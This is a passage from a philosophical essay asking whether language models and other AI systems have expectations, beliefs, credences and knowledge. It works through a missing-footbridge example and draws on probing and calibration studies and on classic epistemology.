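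Two systems can therefore have nearly the same surprisals but compute them differently. This isn't a problem for interpretationists, who judge by behaviour. But if an expectation has to be a particular kind of internal state, surprisal can't show that a model has one. Piloto and colleagues' pictures of the missing cube come closer to showing this, because they are made from the network's internal state.

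### Whether the system uses the mismatch

The infant experiments measure a baby's own behavior by timing how long it looks. In the V-JEPA tests, by contrast, the researchers' own program compares the prediction with the outcome, and the result changes nothing in V-JEPA, including how it processes the next frames.

The same kind of error had changed V-JEPA's weights during training, but the researchers froze the weights before the tests. An impossible event could then produce a large error that the researchers saw, without V-JEPA itself detecting that anything was wrong. Bickhard requires this kind of detection of any system that represents something.

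The 2018 network is a better candidate. Piloto and colleagues computed the divergence and the network never received it, but it measured a revision that the network made. The revised state went into the network's memory and affected its later predictions. Version B goes further, since its own program registers the mismatch and replans. But B predicts little beyond its own movement, while V-JEPA's predictions cover whole scenes.

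Version C is harder to judge. It doesn't receive the surprisal of the error message as a number, but the message enters its context along with the map, so some internal state might represent the conflict between them. An engineer could look for such a state by training a probe to predict the message's surprisal from C's activations. If the probe succeeded, she could remove that information from the activations and see whether C still queried the tool about the other bridges on the same map. If C stopped, that would be good evidence that it had been using the mismatch. If C continued as before, the probe would have found information that C carried but didn't use for this purpose.

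## Belief in language models

Even if an engineer found a state in version C that registered the conflict between the old map and the error message, she would still have to decide whether C had *believed* that the footbridge was standing. If expecting something means believing something about what one hasn't yet observed, an agent without beliefs has no expectations, however large its prediction errors are.

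### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that to believe the footbridge is standing is to have an internal state that represents it as standing and has the right effects on one's other thinking and behaviour. On this view, Version C has the belief if some pattern of activity in its network represents the bridge as standing and causes it to choose the route over the bridge.

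On a dispositional account, believing that the bridge is standing means being disposed to behave as if it were. A courier with this belief will head for the bridge and direct strangers to it. To have it, C would need a similar range of dispositions, but it wouldn't matter which internal states produced them.

Interpretationists also judge by behaviour, but they attribute beliefs and desires together, because a belief alone isn't enough to predict behaviour. If C plans a route over the footbridge, it could believe the bridge is standing and want to deliver the parcel, or believe the bridge is gone and want to drop the parcel in the stream.

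Goldstein and Levinstein think that coding agents now give interpretationists something substantial to explain. These agents break long tasks into parts and try again when a plan fails. But their goals come from a user's prompt, many start each session with no memory of the last, and training may have given them a patchwork of tendencies instead of coherent desires. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

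Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss Grace Helton's argument that beliefs must be revisable. Helton holds that anyone who believes something ought to give it up when faced with strong contrary evidence, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. C's weights are frozen, but it stops planning routes over the footbridge when an error message enters its context. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model could therefore have beliefs in the form of temporary activations, even if the information stored in its weights is too fixed to count.

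### From answering questions to having beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think it is a mistake to start from a theory of belief. They start from what anyone can observe when using a chatbot. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. Asked for the capital of France, it tells us that it is Paris.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
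3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. Anything that answers questions is acting, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
5. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They conclude that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents. They argue that a model's mistakes don't count against this, because children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that children have minds.

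Cappelen and Dever answer thought experiments like the Chinese room by treating the links in steps 2 to 4 as good evidence, not as definitions. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the possibility that he is innocent doesn't weaken the conclusion. Similarly, a system that answers questions without understanding them may be possible, but that is no reason to think ChatGPT is one. They also challenge anyone who accepts the first step but rejects the second to explain why the system keeps answering correctly, given that teachers set exams because correct answers show what students know.

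The most serious reply is that what we know about language models weakens this evidence. If we learned that Jones was an actor on a film set, we would stop treating the knife as evidence of murder, though we wouldn't have proved him innocent. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) makes this kind of point about a model's reports of its own confidence, which may only mimic what people write. The same worry applies to answers about Paris, because people who knew the capital of France wrote the training text, and their knowledge could explain the model's success.

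Cappelen and Dever want a sceptic to identify a feature that minds require and show that language models lack it. The reply that models may be copying their training text doesn't have to do this, because it claims only that their answers are weaker evidence of belief than a person's would be. But it doesn't show that models have no beliefs, since students also learn the capital of France from text that other people wrote. We need evidence that copying would be less likely to produce.

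The argument also infers belief from knowledge, which causes a problem with the missing footbridge. C's answer that the footbridge is standing is false, so C didn't know it, and the argument doesn't directly show that C believed it. If C's many correct answers about other bridges show that it has beliefs, it is natural to credit it with a false one here, but that is a further inference.

### Looking for beliefs inside a network

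Economists can find out how confident a person is by paying her for accuracy. Suppose she states a probability $x$ that the footbridge is standing, and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it is and $1-x^2$ dollars if it isn't. If her real confidence is 0.7, she can expect 79 cents for stating 0.7 but only 70 cents for stating 1. She does best by being honest. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that nobody can pay a language model, and that it might not care about money anyway. But researchers can examine and alter its internal states, which they can't easily do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal mark that distinguishes what the model takes to be true from what it takes to be false. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

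- *Accuracy*: on simple, settled questions that the model ought to get right, the state mostly marks true statements as true.
- *Coherence*: the marks fit together. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks the negation as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- *Uniformity*: the same kind of mark works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the mark when it produces its output, in the way that an agent relies on its beliefs.

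The accuracy requirement applies to the marks as a whole, so a model could meet it despite one false belief about a footbridge. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why models succeed at so many tasks.

To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. In their example, researchers change the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommends the newspaper. But use is generally hard to test, because what an agent does with a belief depends on its goals. For example, an agent can use a true belief to deceive people as well as to inform them.

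Early attempts to find such marks used accuracy alone. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes did very well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France". The data contained no negated statements, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would score about 50% on a balanced set, so some probes apparently did worse than chance. The probes may have learned whether the words in a statement usually go together, as "Paris" and "capital of France" do with or without a "not" between them.

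Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe to be coherent, in the sense of giving consistent answers to a statement and its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile too, because many properties besides truth are coherent in this way. For example, a probe that tracks whether most Westerners believe a statement may also give consistent answers. It would be right on most settled questions as well, so adding a test of accuracy would not exclude it. This is another case of the disjunction problem, and more data of the same kind won't solve it.

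Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark looked for directions in a model's activations that separate true from false statements across a wider range of sentences. They also altered activations along the candidate directions to see how the model's "true" and "false" answers changed, which tests whether the model uses those directions. However, the direction seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity.

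Uniformity is the least convincing of the four as a condition for having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, since a single kind of mark would let researchers identify beliefs on subjects they hadn't tested. But whether C believes that a bridge is standing shouldn't depend on how easy its network is to study. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model that tracks truth in a more piecemeal way might have beliefs in some sense, though it would lack a single belief-like representation.

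### Words and degrees of belief

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a *credence*. Keeling and Street examine three ways researchers try to measure a language model's credences, and doubt that any of them is reliable.

The simplest way to measure a language model's confidence in a claim is to ask the model for a probability. But a program selects each token of the answer partly at random, so a model that outputs "75%" might have output "90%" on another run.

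Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. The counts then depend on settings that the user chooses. One is the *temperature*, $T$, which controls how strongly the program favours the highest-scoring tokens. If C's network gives the answer "standing" a score of 2 and "gone" a score of 1, and these are the only possible answers, the probability of "standing" is

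$$p = \frac{e^{2/T}}{e^{2/T}+e^{1/T}}.$$

The probability of an answer can be 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2, though nothing in the network has changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and allowing the program to select any token. That removes the arbitrariness but doesn't explain why the frequency of an answer should match a credence.

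The third method reads the probabilities directly from the network. Here the difficulty is that the probabilities belong to tokens, while credences belong to propositions. Suppose an engineer asks C whether the footbridge is standing, and C gives these probabilities for the first token of the reply:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 |
| Sure | 0.10 |
| Absolutely | 0.05 |
| No | 0.15 |
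| Probably | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant tokens | 0.08 |

If C's credence is the probability of "Yes", it is 0.50. But "Sure" and "Absolutely" also affirm that the bridge is standing, and adding them gives 0.65. The irrelevant tokens express no view, so perhaps we should count only tokens that affirm or deny. Then the credence is 0.65 divided by 0.80, or about 0.81. This leaves out "Probably", which does express a view, but we have no rule for combining a 0.12 probability of the word "probably" with a 0.50 probability of "yes". And if the engineer asks "Is it true that the footbridge is standing?", all the numbers may change. Keeling and Street conclude that we have no principle for deriving a credence from the probabilities of words. They still think it plausible, though unproven, that models have credences.

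Recent measurements suggest that these difficulties matter in practice. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave language models 160 texts, each with three possible labels. For each label, they asked whether it was correct and, separately, whether it was not. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model run without written reasoning, the sum was off by 0.293 on average when they used first-token probabilities, and by 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities in text. With the first-token method, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For Jev, a model trained specifically to return probabilities for such questions, the sum was off by 0.064.

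A measured "credence" can depend heavily on the question and the method. This could mean that Qwen3.8-27B has no definite credence, or that it has one but these methods measure it badly.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a hidden number that each of a model's responses measures imperfectly. They ask whether this number alone is enough to predict what the model will do.

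They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model had to judge from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the model read about a social science experiment and had to judge which of two groups would have the higher average result.

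The researchers used 16 separate prompts for each case. They asked for a probability as a number in one prompt, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely" in another, and the range that contained the probability in a third. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. They left one of these decisions to the model's judgement and specified a rule for the other 12 in one of three ways.

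The three kinds of rule are equivalent for anyone who wants only the best average result. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has the disease.

- *A threshold.* Screen the patient if $p$ is at least 33.3%.
- *Costs of errors.* Missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. Not screening then costs $2p$ on average and screening costs $1-p$. Screening is cheaper if $2p > 1-p$, which means that $p$ is more than a third.
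- *A bet.* Accepting gains two points if the patient is sick and loses one if not. The average gain is $2p-(1-p)$, or $3p-1$, which is positive if $p$ is more than a third.

The researchers also used ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

They call the hidden number $z$. It lies between 0 and 1, and they fix its scale so that a model's stated probability equals $z$ on average. For each decision, they assume that

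$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{yes}) = \alpha + \beta\,\operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(z)=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

The logit of a probability is negative below one half, zero at one half and positive above it. The researchers estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from some of the cases, with $\beta$ always positive, so that a higher $z$ makes "yes" more likely. Together, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine the value of $z$ at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and $\beta$ determines how sharply the model switches between them. Suppose the two answers are equally likely when $z$ is one third. When $z$ is 0.6, the probability of "yes" is then 0.75 if $\beta$ is 1, and above 0.99 if $\beta$ is 5.

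Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from a model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions in cases they had set aside. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the judgements. One of their measures was the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one hardly improved the predictions.

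The strong models also followed the rules more closely, switching their decisions near the threshold in the instructions however the prompt expressed it. Weaker models switched at different points for equivalent rules, and often accepted bets only at a higher probability. For the strongest models, the formula's predictions remained accurate when the researchers estimated it from two kinds of rule and tested it on the third, or from two domains and tested it on the remaining one. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance.

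This is compatible with the finding that Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities don't add up, because the two experiments tested different things. A model's responses can vary with one hidden number even if the probabilities it states are incoherent, just as a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high can still help us predict which days people will wear coats. Smolin and Wilder also had the models write out their reasoning before each response, while Li and colleagues did not.

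### Prediction without an inner state

For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that the strongest models have degrees of belief. The main reason for doubt was that a model's behaviour changes with the wording of the prompt, but here one number predicted responses to 16 quite different prompts. The test also allows for false beliefs, as it should, because a model that was confidently wrong about every patient could be just as predictable.

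The evidence on desires is narrower. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt specified the goal, so the experiment mostly tested whether a model had a belief to combine with it. A spreadsheet that computed a patient's risk and applied whichever rule the user selected would pass the kidney test perfectly. It couldn't play Werewolf, and interpretationists care about this sort of breadth. Still, every decision in the experiment was a single choice, and Smolin and Wilder say longer tasks remain to be tested.

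A representationalist can accept all these results and still ask where the belief is. The researchers inferred $z$ from a model's responses and didn't look for it in the network. The network may compute something like $z$ and use it for every decision, or it may work out each response separately from the same facts about the patient. In the second case, the responses would vary together without any single state causing them all. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to settle whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

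Researchers could combine the two approaches by training a probe to predict $z$ from a model's activations, then raising the value that the probe reads and checking whether all 16 responses change as the formula predicts. If they did, the state would do well on use and probably on coherence, and a representationalist would have much less to object to. If only the stated probability changed, the probe would have found a state that controls the model's reports but not its decisions.

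### Whose belief it would be

Suppose two delivery robots run version C with the same weights. One has the old map in its context and the other has a new map without the footbridge. It is more natural to say that each conversation has its own belief about the bridge than that the model has both, because the model would then believe both that the bridge is standing and that it is gone. But both robots may output that wheels can't cross a gap. That information comes from their shared weights, so there is less reason to attribute it to either conversation alone.

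Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's answers depend on the individual conversation. They gave 30 cases from each domain to two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, and the researchers asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation among a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Responses given after one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than responses given after the same piece. So a model seems to start different conversations with similar beliefs, which then diverge.

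Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar division in reply to the objection that models are too unstable to have beliefs. A conversation about poetry and one about chess might involve two agents, each fairly stable. Or there might be one agent with a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, whose outputs don't always match its beliefs. The second suggestion would need independent evidence of what the model believes, since otherwise any inconsistency could be explained away as a lie.

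A third candidate is a *persona*, a character that a model maintains in its outputs and that can recur in many conversations. Suppose an engineer instructs C to write as a gloomy dispatcher who thinks every footbridge has collapsed. C outputs "That bridge will be gone by now" but still sends the robot over it, which suggests that C is only playing a part. If C also routed the robot around footbridges in every conversation where it wrote as the dispatcher, it would be more reasonable to attribute the belief to the persona.

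In the case of the missing footbridge, the conversation seems the best candidate for what expected the bridge, because the old map is in C's context and not in its weights. If so, and someone clears the context while the robot is on its way to the stream, whatever expected the bridge no longer exists when the robot arrives. A new conversation that begins at the bank with only a picture of the barrier could infer that an earlier plan had relied on a bridge, but it would have had no expectation of its own to be disappointed.

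## Knowledge and failure outside training

When version C sent a robot over the missing footbridge, the conversation that planned the route may have believed that the bridge was standing. It didn't know this, because nobody can know something false. But people can expect something that turns out to be false. Many people expected Hillary Clinton to win the American presidential election of 2016, and she lost. One might say loosely that they "knew" she would win, but most philosophers treat this as exaggeration, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001).

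When a machine blunders in unfamiliar conditions, the blunder shows that it lacked some piece of knowledge. People sometimes also conclude that the machine expected nothing and was only repeating patterns from its training. But the blunder is no evidence that it had no expectation, because an agent with a false expectation would blunder in the same way.

### Custom and the chicken

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, asks why we expect a flame to be hot. Someone who had just arrived in the world, however clever, would see one event follow another but couldn't infer what would come next. After feeling the heat of many flames, she would expect the next one to be hot. Hume thinks reasoning can't explain the change, because the thousandth flame is no different from the first, and reasoning from one flame would lead to the same conclusion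 as reasoning from a thousand. He concludes that custom, or habit, produces the expectation.

If Hume is right that repetition produces our expectations, a machine's expectations could be genuine even though repetition produced them. But Hume also says that belief requires a feeling that makes an idea livelier than a daydream and gives it more influence on thought and action. A trained network could have states with that influence, but whether it could have the feeling is a separate question.

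Bertrand Russell, in *On Induction* (1912), describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell says that expectations like the chicken's are often misleading but "nevertheless exist", and he distinguishes what causes an expectation from what would justify it. The chicken's last expectation was mistaken, but that is no reason to deny that it had one. Donald Davidson would deny it because chickens have no language, but that objection applies equally to the mornings when the food arrived.

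It is harder to say whether the chicken *knew* on those earlier mornings that food was coming. The same question arises for any system that does well in familiar conditions and badly elsewhere.

### Being right without knowing

On the traditional analysis, someone knows something if it is true, she believes it and her belief is justified. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and Russell had already described a similar case, in which someone looks at a clock that shows noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and justified, but she doesn't seem to know the time, because she is only right by luck.

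According to a simple version of *reliabilism*, someone knows something if it is true, she believes it, and a reliable process produced the belief, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. Fred Dretske wanted an account of this kind partly so that a frog or a dog could know things without having to justify them. It might suit machines for the same reason.

A second approach requires that the belief be *safe*. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains, someone knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. Philosophers say something could easily have happened if it happens in a possible situation close to the actual one. The belief about the clock isn't safe, because the person could easily have looked a few minutes earlier and got the time wrong.

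On the afternoon before the crew removed the footbridge, version A's map record of it was still true. If we grant that the record counts as a belief, and most of the map's records are correct, a simple reliabilist can say that A knew the bridge was there, because a reliable process produced the belief. But the crew could easily have come one night earlier, and A would have output the same route. So the record wasn't safe, and A didn't know. A courier looking at the bridge that afternoon did know, because she would have noticed if it had gone.

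A year earlier, when nobody was thinking of removing the bridge, A's record was presumably safe. So A could have lost its knowledge during the year without any change in the record, the program or the bridge. This seems odd, but something similar happens to people. If a shop plans to change its opening hours next week, a customer who remembers the old hours is already relying on luck.

Versions of safety differ in how much luck they allow. Timothy Williamson allows no false belief in any close situation, while Duncan Pritchard allows a few outside the very closest ones. On Pritchard's view, A might still know about the bridge if the crew's visit had been one remote possibility among many, but that is hard to claim when an order was already in the crew's diary.

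Safety may also make it too difficult to know about the future. Someone who read in a newspaper in 2009 that London would host the 2012 Olympics was right. But everything could have been the same in 2009 and the British economy could still have collapsed before 2012, preventing the Games. If that possibility counts as close, the reader didn't know that London would host them. A view this strict implies that the chicken never knew it would be fed, but also that its owner hardly ever knew he would have breakfast.

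### Fake barns

In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) describes a man called Henry who is driving through the countryside with his son. Henry points at a barn and says, "That's a barn." He has good eyesight and a clear view, so we would normally say that he knows it is one. But he has just driven into a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, and he is looking at a real barn only by chance. Goldman thinks that once we learn this, we would be strongly inclined to say Henry doesn't know it is a barn, because he would have said the same about a fake.

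The barn itself caused Henry's belief, and he has the same evidence he would have in any other district. The difference is that here he might easily have been looking at a fake. Goldman suggests that to know something, a person must be able to tell the actual situation apart from every *relevant* alternative in which the belief would be false. He doesn't settle which alternatives are relevant, though a fake barn in Sweden presumably isn't. He is attracted to the view that the meaning of "know" leaves the answer partly open, so that it depends on what the speaker has in mind.

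A trained network can be in the same position as Henry among the fake barns. Suppose version B's camera software classifies anything pale as a path, and it correctly classifies a dry path on a sunny day. If there are pale, flooded banks round the next bend, then on Goldman's account the software doesn't know that this is a path. If the nearest such bank is in another country, perhaps it does. We can't settle this by examining the network, because the answer depends on the network's surroundings.

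### How widely to draw the conditions

Reliabilists also have to say which process they are assessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Smith, who sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is one near his house. The process that produced his belief could be described as perception, vision, or seeing a maple on a sunny afternoon. These may differ in how often they produce true beliefs, and nothing obviously makes one of them the correct description. This is called the *generality problem*.

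It arises in an acute form for trained systems. Suppose that version B's software is right about 99% of scenes in daylight and 60% at dusk, and that nine in ten of the scenes it classifies are in daylight. Its overall rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.951.$$

One evening the software correctly classifies a path. If we describe the process as "classifying scenes", it is right about 95% of the time, and the software seems to know that this is a path. If we describe it as "classifying scenes at dusk", it is right 60% of the time, and the software doesn't seem to know. We could narrow the description until it fitted only this path at this moment, and then the rate would be 100%.

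Jack Lyons proposes that the relevant process is the whole algorithm, together with any factors, such as lighting, that have a lawlike effect on how it works, so the software's classifications at noon and at dusk come from different processes. On this view, its poor record at dusk doesn't prevent it from knowing things at noon. Williamson reaches a similar conclusion about a person who looks at a pencil on a desk and slowly backs away until it is a blur. She can know that the pencil is there when she is close to it, although her eyes would mislead her from across the room.

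So failure outside training doesn't show that a system knew nothing within it. That seems right for the camera software at noon, but Lyons's proposal is less helpful with version A. A's program looks up every crossing the same way, whether the bridge is sound or about to come down. The crew's order affects nothing in A, so it can't be one of the factors that pick out the process. If the map is correct for 98% of crossings, A's lookup counts as 98% reliable even for a bridge that will be gone by morning. A reliabilist who thinks that is too generous will probably need to add a condition like safety.

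The map also gets less reliable as it ages. The encyclopedia describes a related "temporality problem", raised by Matthew Frise, who points out that weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago. We have to decide whether to judge a process by its current reliability, its past reliability, or both. A's developers might correctly quote the map's accuracy on the day they installed it, but that figure would be of little use to anyone at the stream now.

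### The brain in a vat

In a familiar sceptical story, a scientist keeps a brain alive in a vat, and a computer sends it the signals it would have received from a body. The brain experiences walking across a footbridge that does not exist. The question is whether it knows anything.

Internalists and externalists agree that a brain in a vat doesn't know it is crossing a bridge, because it isn't crossing one, but they disagree about whether its belief is justified. Internalists think justification depends only on what is inside the subject, such as her experiences. A person on a real bridge may have exactly the same experiences as the brain, so if her belief is justified, the brain's is too. A simple reliabilist, who is an externalist, has to say that the brain's beliefs about its surroundings are unjustified, since the process that produces them is almost always wrong. Many people find this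 harsh, because the brain is doing its best with the evidence it has. Some reliabilists reply that the brain's beliefs are excusable but not justified. Others judge a process by how well it works in normal conditions, rather than in a vat.

Suppose the computer makes the brain believe that it is raining, and it happens to be raining outside the laboratory. The brain has a true belief, and internalists can say it is justified. But the belief is true by luck, as with the stopped clock, so it doesn't seem to be knowledge. The brain could plausibly know that two and three make five, since its arithmetic doesn't depend on the signals being accurate.

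Version C's two mornings raise the same disagreement on a smaller scale. If C is given the same old map on the day before the bridge was removed and on the day after, everything inside it could be the same both times. If C has beliefs that can be justified, an internalist should say that its belief about the bridge was equally justified on both days, even though it was true only on the first.

The sceptic uses the brain in a vat to argue that we don't know much either. If I know I have hands, I should know that I am not a handless brain in a vat, but I seem unable to rule that out. Defenders of safety reply that a person with hands could not easily have been such a brain, so her belief that she isn't one is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on Goldman's approach, the vat is too remote an alternative to be relevant, so she can have ordinary knowledge without ruling it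 out.

Hilary Putnam offered a different reply in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), by asking what the brain's words refer to. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A thinker's word refers to vats only if there is a suitable causal connection between her use of the word and real vats.
2. A brain that has always been in a vat has no such connection, because its uses of "vat" come from the computer's signals.
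3. So its word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats. At most it refers to something in the signals or the program.
4. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it isn't thinking the truth about its situation.
5. So if I can think that I am a brain in a vat, in the ordinary sense of those words, I am not one.

If this is right, the brain's thought "there is a bridge ahead" may be true, because it is about whatever pattern in the computer regularly causes that thought. The brain might then know a good deal about these patterns. The argument works less well for someone whose brain was put in a vat last night. She has seen real bridges, so her words still refer to them, and most of her new beliefs about her surroundings are false.

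### How far a text-trained system is like the brain

Putnam also considered a machine that could hold a conversation about apples but had no senses. He pointed out that two such machines could go on talking to each other even if the rest of the world vanished, and he denied that they would be referring to apples. A language model without tools resembles this machine and, like the brain in the vat, can't check its input against anything else.

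But version C's signals have a different source from the brain's. Putnam imagined that the vat and its computer had come about by chance, so nobody who had seen a tree was responsible for the brain's "tree" signals. People who had seen bridges wrote much of the text that trained version C, and on some accounts its words inherit their reference from those writers. Hume remarks that we learn about past ages from books and must follow the testimony back to eyewitnesses. We can usually trace a sentence about a bridge in a surveyor's report to an eyewitness, but we can trace the brain's experience of a bridge only to a computer.

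This also means that text can convey knowledge, as it does to people who have never visited Lima. The brain is wrong about its surroundings as a whole, whereas a language model may be right about Paris and wrong about a footbridge. Version C can also query its mapping tool to check for errors, which the brain cannot do.

A brain in a vat can test its expectations by acting, which a model that only continues text cannot do. When the brain tries to walk, the computer changes the brain's incoming signals as a real walk would, so the brain can find that what it expected was wrong. The model is more like someone who has read about bridges all her life but has no way to step onto one.

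### Telling when an answer is likely to be wrong

The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is perfectly reliable as a clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is one. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. He is right, but many people doubt that he is justified, since for all he can tell the belief might be a hunch. A network could likewise be reliable but have no information about when its answers are reliable, so researchers have tested whether models have this information.

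A model is *calibrated* if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of 100 footbridges being in place, about 80 of them should be. One failure is little evidence that a model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model that assigns 0.98 to each of 100 footbridges will still be wrong about roughly 2 of them, and the missing footbridge may be one of those. Calibration also doesn't show which answers are wrong. If 70% of footbridges are standing, a model that assigns 0.7 to every one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the standing ones from the missing ones.

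In the influential early paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct, which they called P(True). Larger models did this fairly well, at least when the questions were in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

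More recent models are often too confident about practical tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that newer and larger models were typically no better at predicting their own success on coding tasks, although Claude models did improve. Several models learned to reduce their overconfidence, but none eliminated it.

*Blind Spots* (2026) describes a test in which models estimated their chance of completing a command-line task before starting it. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average estimate was than the actual success rate.

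| Model | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

All the models lowered their estimates of success for the harder tasks, so they were responding to something about the difficulty, but their estimates fell by less than their success rates. Harder tasks aren't necessarily outside a model's training. If the same pattern held for tasks that are, it would be dangerous, because the model would be most overconfident where it was most likely to fail.

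Developers can correct a model's confidence by comparing it with results on questions with known answers. The usual measure of the remaining mismatch is *expected calibration error*. Researchers calculate it by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the error was between 0.16 and 0.27 for four models' stated confidence, and between 0.03 and 0.11 for a confidence measure that the researchers had calibrated separately. Both confidence measures helped predict which questions the models would later decline to answer, so the models' behaviour seems to depend on something related to how likely they are to be right.

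### Why calibration may not carry over

A correction that works on familiar questions can fail on others even if the model gets no worse at any particular kind of question. Suppose version C gives a confidence of 0.8 to each of 300 records of footbridges. Of these bridges, 200 are stone, and 190 of them are standing. The other 100 are wooden, and 50 of them are standing. In total, 240 of the 300 bridges, or 80%, are standing, so C is calibrated on these records.

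The firm moves C to a valley where wooden bridges are more common. C again gives 0.8 to 300 records, but this time 100 are of stone bridges and 200 are of wooden ones. If the same proportion of each kind is standing as before, 95 stone bridges and 100 wooden ones are standing, or 195 out of 300. C is now right 65% of the time at a confidence of 0.8, because that confidence was an average over the two kinds of bridge and their mixture has changed. A flood that swept away most of the wooden bridges would lower C's accuracy further.

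This is a version of the generality problem, because whether C counts as calibrated depends on which records we include. We can't calculate from the old records what the mixture will be in the next valley. We have to assume that the new cases resemble the old ones, an assumption Hume thought we make from custom.

Experiments have found such failures. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that the statistical guarantee behind its method no longer holds when the test questions and calibration questions come from different sources. One variant did well on familiar data, but when the researchers transferred it between sets of maths problems, it did worse than the model's uncorrected token probabilities. Another variant transferred better. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a training method, developed on maths problems, that also improved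 calibration on science and trivia questions, though calibration on these unfamiliar questions remained difficult.

A model that can't be sure of an answer can decline to give one. If Henry said only that he could see something that looked like a barn, he would be right about the fakes too. Abstaining could therefore make the answers a system does give safer. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested rules for abstaining that were meant to keep errors below 10% of the answers given. In unfamiliar conditions, the four combinations of model and rule answered between 33% and 60% of the questions on average, and about 5% or 6% of those answers were wrong. But the error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 6 of the 27 tests of each combination, when the rules allowed for about 3.

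One partial remedy is to include unfamiliar cases when fitting the correction. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites work by Amita Kamath and colleagues, who trained a separate program to predict a model's errors and found that examples from outside the model's usual subject helped it do so. For version C, this might mean adding records from a few flooded valleys, so that it learned to be less confident about wooden bridges after heavy rain. It would still have no basis for lowering its confidence in a sound footbridge that a crew had removed unannounced on a dry night.

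## Understanding and models of the world

Suppose two dispatchers have both memorised that the delivery robot takes 12 minutes to reach number 14, 15 minutes to reach number 20 and 9 minutes to reach the school. Only one understands that the first two routes cross the stream. When they hear that the footbridge is gone, she can work out that the first two deliveries will be late and the third won't, while her colleague has to wait to find out which are late.

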